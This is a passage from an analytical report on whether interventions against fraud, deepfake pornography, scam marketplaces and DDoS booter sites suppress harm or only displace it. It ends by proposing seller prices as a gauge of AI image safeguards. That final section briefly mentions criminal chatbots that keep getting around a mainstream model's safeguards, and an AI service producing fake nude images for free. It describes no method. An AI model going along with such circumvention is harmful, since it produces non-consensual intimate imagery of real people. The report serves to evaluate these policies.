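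UK Finance objects that the evaluation misses scams that take a long time to discover. Frontier Economics dated each scam by when it happened and counted only those reported within six months. UK Finance counts claims when firms close them, and by that measure authorised fraud losses rose 19% in 2025. Both can be right, because victims may take 18 months to report an investment scam, and many of the claims closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule took effect.

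Newer figures are harder to explain this way. In the first half of 2026, authorised fraud losses rose 22% to £316 million and cases rose 25%, according to Business Quarter. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, and people usually notice within weeks that something they bought hasn't arrived. The rule probably reduced fraud in its first year, but fraud then seems to have started growing again.

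The rule's benefits may also be small relative to its costs. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million, assuming that the rule had caused the whole increase in international scams. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The true benefit is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out victims' distress and attributes all of that increase to the rule.

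### Australia and Singapore

British banks complain that only they have to pay. They would benefit from sharing the cost, but 58% of authorised fraud cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms, which can act before a victim contacts the bank. In one British test, a major platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements when it used intelligence that UK Finance had helped to share.

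Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. Most of these duties should start on 31 March 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin (2026), says companies that break the rules face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue for damages. Victims can complain about all three industries to a single body, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC.

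The government has also proposed automatic refunds for losses under A$3,000. Unlike in Britain, larger losses would not be refunded by default. Consumer Action (2026), in a joint submission with other consumer groups, warns that the framework is on course to be weak and to leave victims with no chance of compensation. The detailed codes are still drafts, so there are no results yet to test that warning.

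Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets duties for banks and telecoms companies. For example, banks must send real-time alerts about outgoing payments, and telecoms companies must filter scam texts. If a bank neglects its duties, it pays for the victim's loss. If the bank has met its duties but the telecoms company has not, the telecoms company pays. If both have met theirs, the victim bears the loss. The framework covers phishing, in which criminals steal a customer's login details and move the money themselves, so it would not help someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending money.

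A separate law, in force since July 2025, is more useful to such victims. It lets Singapore's police order banks to restrict a person's transfers when she refuses to believe she is being scammed. Such an order seriously intrudes on someone who has committed no crime, but it could have protected the grandparent who ignored the teller. Another law, the Online Criminal Harms Act, lets the authorities order platforms to act against scams.

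### Honest customers, careless customers and new routes

Scams are so rare among ordinary payments that even a good detection system mostly delays honest people. In Britain, scams account for about £116 of every £1 million that people transfer. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a bank's system catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it stops 80 scams and delays 9,999 honest payments, or about 125 for each scam it stops. These delays may be acceptable if they last an hour and the payments are large, but not if someone loses a house because her deposit arrives late.

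Frontier Economics found that the extra checks mainly affected riskier payments, such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and saw no clear sign that people were using bank transfers less. Customers who often send money to family abroad presumably face more delays than most.

Refunds could also make people careless, but there is little evidence of this so far. Only 24% of consumers knew about the British rule in January 2025, so most people could not have been counting on a refund. Firms reject just 3% of claims because the customer took too little care, but this may understate carelessness, since firms say the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Carelessness could become a bigger problem as more people learn about the refunds.

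The concern that fraud will move elsewhere has more support. British losses to international transfer scams, which the refund rule doesn't cover, were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. The consumer group Which? (2026) also points to a sharp increase in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule doesn't cover either, grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already rising before the regulator finalised the rule.

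Even if the rule caused the entire £39 million increase in international scams, that increase is a little over half of the £73 million fall in domestic ones. Fraudsters also lose some victims when they change routes, because someone willing to make a quick bank transfer may balk at opening a cryptocurrency account.

### When the buyer wants no money

None of this affects Peter, who wants a picture of his colleague rather than her money. She sends him no money, so her bank has no transfer to delay. If he posts the picture to humiliate her, his reward is her distress or his friends' laughter, which a bank can't withhold.

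If Peter instead blackmails his colleague by threatening to publish the picture, he needs a way to receive the money. The same checks and delays could block the payment, but they would not stop him from publishing the picture.

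## Suppression or displacement: judging whether an intervention worked

After British payment firms had to start refunding scam victims, international scams rose by about half as much as domestic ones fell. If the refund rule caused both changes, anyone who looked only at domestic scams would credit it with about twice its net effect.

Suppose a deepfake site that received 1,000 new posts a week shuts down. Suppression means total abuse stays lower than it would otherwise have been. If other sites gain 1,000 posts a week, displacement is full and the closure has suppressed nothing. If they gain 400, displacement is partial and the total falls by 600 a week. Adaptation means the same people carry on in a different way, for example when the operator reopens under a new address or starts taking cryptocurrency.

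Other sites could also gain 1,500 posts. Displacement can't explain all of that, so either the closure attracted new people or the trade was growing anyway.

### What a closure does not measure

Police and technology companies often announce how many sites they have closed or domains they have seized. These numbers measure how much work they did but not how many people were spared abuse, because a seller can have a new web address by the next morning.

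Counting posts is better, but it still doesn't measure harm. One fake nude that reaches everyone in a girl's school may hurt her more than 100 posts about a film star hurt the star. Closing a large site can also help victims even if all its users move elsewhere, because its archive disappears and somebody has to upload the old videos again.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish fake intimate images. On 5 May, MrDeepFakes announced it was closing because a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently. The timing suggests that the Act prompted the provider to withdraw, but nobody has confirmed this.

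MrDeepFakes had itself benefited from an earlier closure. It launched a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) examined what happened on three other sites. They name only 4chan and call the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. The data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote.

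Activity on the sites was already changing before the vote, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The researchers built a synthetic control, a forecast of what would have happened without the intervention. They based it on the same site's forums for other kinds of pornography, which the Act and the closure should have affected much less.

For example, suppose that until April, the number of weekly posts in a site's deepfake forum closely matched 60% of the number in its celebrity forum plus 40% of the number in its TikTok forum. The same formula is then used to forecast the following months. If it predicts 1,000 posts in a week and the deepfake forum gets 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 additional posts.

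Such a gap could also arise by chance. To check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other forums as if it had been the target. They then ranked the forums by how far each departed from its forecast after the vote, relative to the forecast's error before the vote.

| Forum or tag | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from the forecast | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
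| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

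A forum would rank first out of 27 by chance about 4% of the time, so the results for Website A are unlikely to be due to chance. The 4chan result is less certain, because ranking first out of ten would happen by chance 10% of the time. The changes in "Fakes" and "Celebrities" could easily be due to chance.

The increases equaled roughly half of the average weekly posts during the study in Website A's deepfake forum and about a third on the 4chan board, but only around a ninth under Website B's "AI-generated" tag.

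The 4chan figure includes replies as well as requests. Of 1,000 opening posts the researchers read on the board, 86.1% asked for synthetic intimate imagery. Discussions averaged about 12 posts, so an extra 3,294 posts would mean roughly 240 more requests a week. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, classmates and coworkers, whereas Website A accepts only people who are well known in some way.

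### Too much growth for displacement alone

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved abuse between sites instead of reducing it. They have good evidence that sharing didn't collapse on these three sites, but much weaker evidence that it moved there from MrDeepFakes.

The study didn't subtract MrDeepFakes' losses from the other sites' gains, but its figures allow a rough estimate. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors in an earlier count, or about 134 posts a week over the site's seven years. Even if it was three times as busy by the end, Website A alone gained far more posts than MrDeepFakes lost.

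The number of new contributors also suggests that displacement from MrDeepFakes did not cause most of the growth on Website A. An extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks makes about 2,560, more than had ever posted on MrDeepFakes according to that count. The total may include some people twice, since the researchers counted anyone who had not posted for two months as newly active. It may also include people who had only watched videos on MrDeepFakes and then started posting elsewhere.

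A new, better AI image or video generator would bring more posts to a deepfake forum but hardly any to a forum for ordinary pornography. The forecast would therefore leave out the extra posts, and the method would count them as an effect of the Act and the closure.

Posting on Website A's deepfake forum also began to rise above its forecast in mid-March, more than a month before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the Act, but they are unlikely to have foreseen that MrDeepFakes would lose a supplier. The researchers tried 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, as an alternative starting date and found a similar increase of 763 posts a week. The estimate therefore doesn't depend much on the starting date, but this test doesn't show what started the growth.

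Other events make the results harder to interpret. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and was still recovering when the House voted. Civitai banned models of real people in May. On Website B, some users may have switched from the "Celebrities" tag to "AI-generated" for fear of the law, which would look like a fall in the first and a rise in the second.

The study can't separate the effects of the Act from those of MrDeepFakes closing either, because the two events came only a week apart. If the Act deterred 200 posts a week and the closure sent 300 to Website A, Website A would still gain 100 posts a week, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the Act had failed.

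The study also did not test the Act's main tool for victims, the duty to remove images within 48 hours. That duty took effect in May 2026, almost eight months after the data end. The researchers saw no evidence of takedowns on any of the sites, and Website A seems to offer no way to request one. Website A's response to the new duty would be a much better test of the law than its users' reaction to a vote in Congress.

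### From Huione to Tudou to Xinbi

Guarantee marketplaces, where scammers buy services from strangers, are easier to track across closures because their payments appear on a public ledger. On 13 May 2025, Telegram banned thousands of channels belonging to Huione Guarantee and its smaller rival Xinbi Guarantee.

Huione had prepared for the ban. It had bought 30% of another marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026), and it now encouraged its sellers to move there. By late June, six weeks after the ban, displacement looked complete. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports measurements by the tracing company Elliptic showing that payments into Huione had fallen to almost nothing, while Tudou's users had more than doubled and its incoming payments matched Huione's old volume.

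The displacement looked less complete by December. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* reports that Tudou's activity had fallen by about 74%. Xinbi had rebuilt its channels on Telegram, and its daily incoming payments had nearly doubled since the day before the ban. Other small marketplaces also grew. But Huione and its affiliates had dominated the trade until the 2025 crackdown, so a smaller rival would have to do much more than double to replace them. Total trade may therefore have fallen, though TRM Labs and Elliptic don't necessarily track the same accounts, and neither gives a total for all marketplaces before and after the ban.

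Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police, and Xinbi became the leading marketplace. According to the RUSI commentary, Telegram had decided to stop prohibiting such markets, on the grounds that they help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. That decision is one reason Xinbi recovered so well after Telegram had banned it.

Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that the United States went further in September 2026. It sanctioned Xinbi, got a warrant to seize its Telegram channels and took $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency accounts linked to it. By then Xinbi had processed at least $24 billion. Earlier in the year it was handling $35 million a day, so the money seized equals about a day and a half of trade at that rate.

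In June 2025, Xinbi began moving users to a separate messaging app and its own payment service. The US sanctions covered the developers of both. After the seizure, Xinbi announced that it would switch from USDT to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Tom Robinson of Elliptic expects Xinbi to try to relaunch but thinks the sanctions will make this very difficult.

Whether the ban seems to have worked depends on when someone checks. In June 2025 it seemed to have achieved nothing, but by December it may have reduced the trade somewhat. None of the figures shows whether scammers robbed fewer people.

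### Seizing sites that sell cyberattacks

Police have repeatedly tried to close "booter" websites, another criminal service that needs no skill to use. For a few dollars, a booter floods another website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. This is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies police action against booters, whose harm researchers can measure more directly than that of fake nudes. Attackers often bounce their traffic off badly configured servers, so researchers run decoys that imitate such servers and record attacks regardless of which booter sold them. The team also used records from a security company and the booters' own counts.

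| Police action | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for DDoS services, December 2017 to June 2018 | Attacks on British targets stopped growing | About six months, ending soon after the advertisements did |
| Seizure of 15 domains, December 2018 | Significant fall | About six weeks |
| Seizure of 49 domains, December 2022 | Fall of 20% to 40% | Six weeks at most |
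| Seizure of 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | Not applicable |

Some booters had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one service whose domain was seized in December 2018 had registered a spare six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, the spare domain was among the million most popular sites in the world.

The December 2022 action reduced traffic to the booters it targeted, but attacks recovered within six weeks. Of the 48 booters affected, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours, but their new domains attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. The two biggest booters had survived, and new ones were opening. Counting only visits to the seized services would have greatly overstated the action's effect on attacks.

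If attacks fell by 30% for six weeks, the police prevented about 3.5% of a year's attacks. The real figure could be lower, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

In May 2023 police seized domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted the previous December. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first seizures may have driven out the less committed operators and left those determined to continue. They also found that forum members had become more afraid of arrest and less likely to think that booters were legal. These changes in attitude could reduce attacks too slowly for a study of a few weeks to detect.

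The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, and their effect lasted longer than that of any of the seizures, perhaps because they were aimed at buyers. After a booter is seized, its customers can switch to another, but a teenager who learns that the attacks are a crime may no longer want to use one. The evidence that the advertisements worked is fairly convincing, since attacks on other countries kept rising while those on Britain did not. But similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

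### Better ways to keep score

The total across all sites is the most useful basic measure, because it doesn't change when a seller or customer moves between sites. For guarantee marketplaces, tracing companies could publish a monthly total for a fixed list of services. For nudification, researchers could track visits to a list of sites and add new ones as they appear. They would still miss private groups and people who run models at home.

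A site can grow by taking another site's users or by attracting people who are new to deepfake abuse. The second kind of growth is worse because it adds abusers. The two groups can't be told apart in Website A's figures, because someone who has posted deepfakes elsewhere for years counts as newly active when he first posts there. Researchers could match usernames across sites, although people who fear the law are more likely to change theirs.

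Time to recovery depends on what is measured. After the December 2022 seizures, the typical returning booter reopened in less than a day, attacks took about six weeks to recover, and most of the old customers never came back to the reopened sites. Only the recovery time for attacks measures how long potential victims were safer.

Victims' own reports come closest to measuring harm, but their number also depends on how easy it is to report. The US complaint website that opened in May 2026 will probably produce more reports even if abuse falls. A survey that asks the same question every year avoids this problem, but it has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 5% in the share of teenagers who say they were victims, researchers would need to survey roughly 8,000 teenagers each time.

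Research on sex advertising shows why it is worth checking for displacement. Two large advertising sites closed in 2018, around the time Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study that found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased significantly on foreign sites outside the reach of US law.

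### Price as a measure of safeguards

Sellers' prices are public, so researchers can collect them without buying anything or finding victims. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* proposes judging safeguards by these prices. This assumes that sellers charge more when safeguards make fake nudes harder to produce.

The forum member who offered fake nudes in spring 2023 charged $1 for one, $8 for ten, $40 for 50 and $75 for 90. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found prices of 10 to 50 cents in 2026. The price of a single image therefore seems to have fallen by 50% to 90%, which would suggest that safeguards had become much weaker.

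That conclusion would be premature, because computing also became cheaper. The costs in this example are invented:

| Part of the price | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Seller's time | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| Getting around safeguards | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Profit | $0.20 | $0.07 |
| Total | $1.00 | $0.30 |

The price falls by 70% even though safeguards cost the seller as much as before. Cheaper computing, automation and competition account for the whole drop.

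The real comparison has other weaknesses. It compares one man's offer on a forum with the prices of many automated websites, and the pictures have probably improved since then. Most of the fall in price may also have happened by July 2024, when the websites that Gibson and colleagues examined already charged an average of 31 cents, well within the range for 2026.

Comparing the price with that of a harmless picture would remove some of these problems. In the invented example, a seller of ordinary photo edits whose other costs and profit were the same would charge 80 cents in 2023 and 10 cents in 2026. The difference between the two sellers' prices would be 20 cents in both years, correctly showing that safeguards had not changed.

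Even this difference would reflect more than the effect of refusals, because a nudification site also has to pay affiliates and payment intermediaries and replace suppliers that drop it. If the site runs an open-weight model that never refuses, a mainstream developer's safeguards don't add to its costs and can affect its price only by sending it more customers. The measure should work better for criminal chatbots that secretly rely on a mainstream model, because their sellers have to keep getting around its safeguards.

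Price changes over a few weeks would be easier to interpret than those over three years, because computing costs barely change within weeks. If researchers had recorded nudification sites' prices every week, they could check whether sellers offered discounts in early January 2026, when Grok was making similar pictures for free, and raised their prices again after X restricted Grok.
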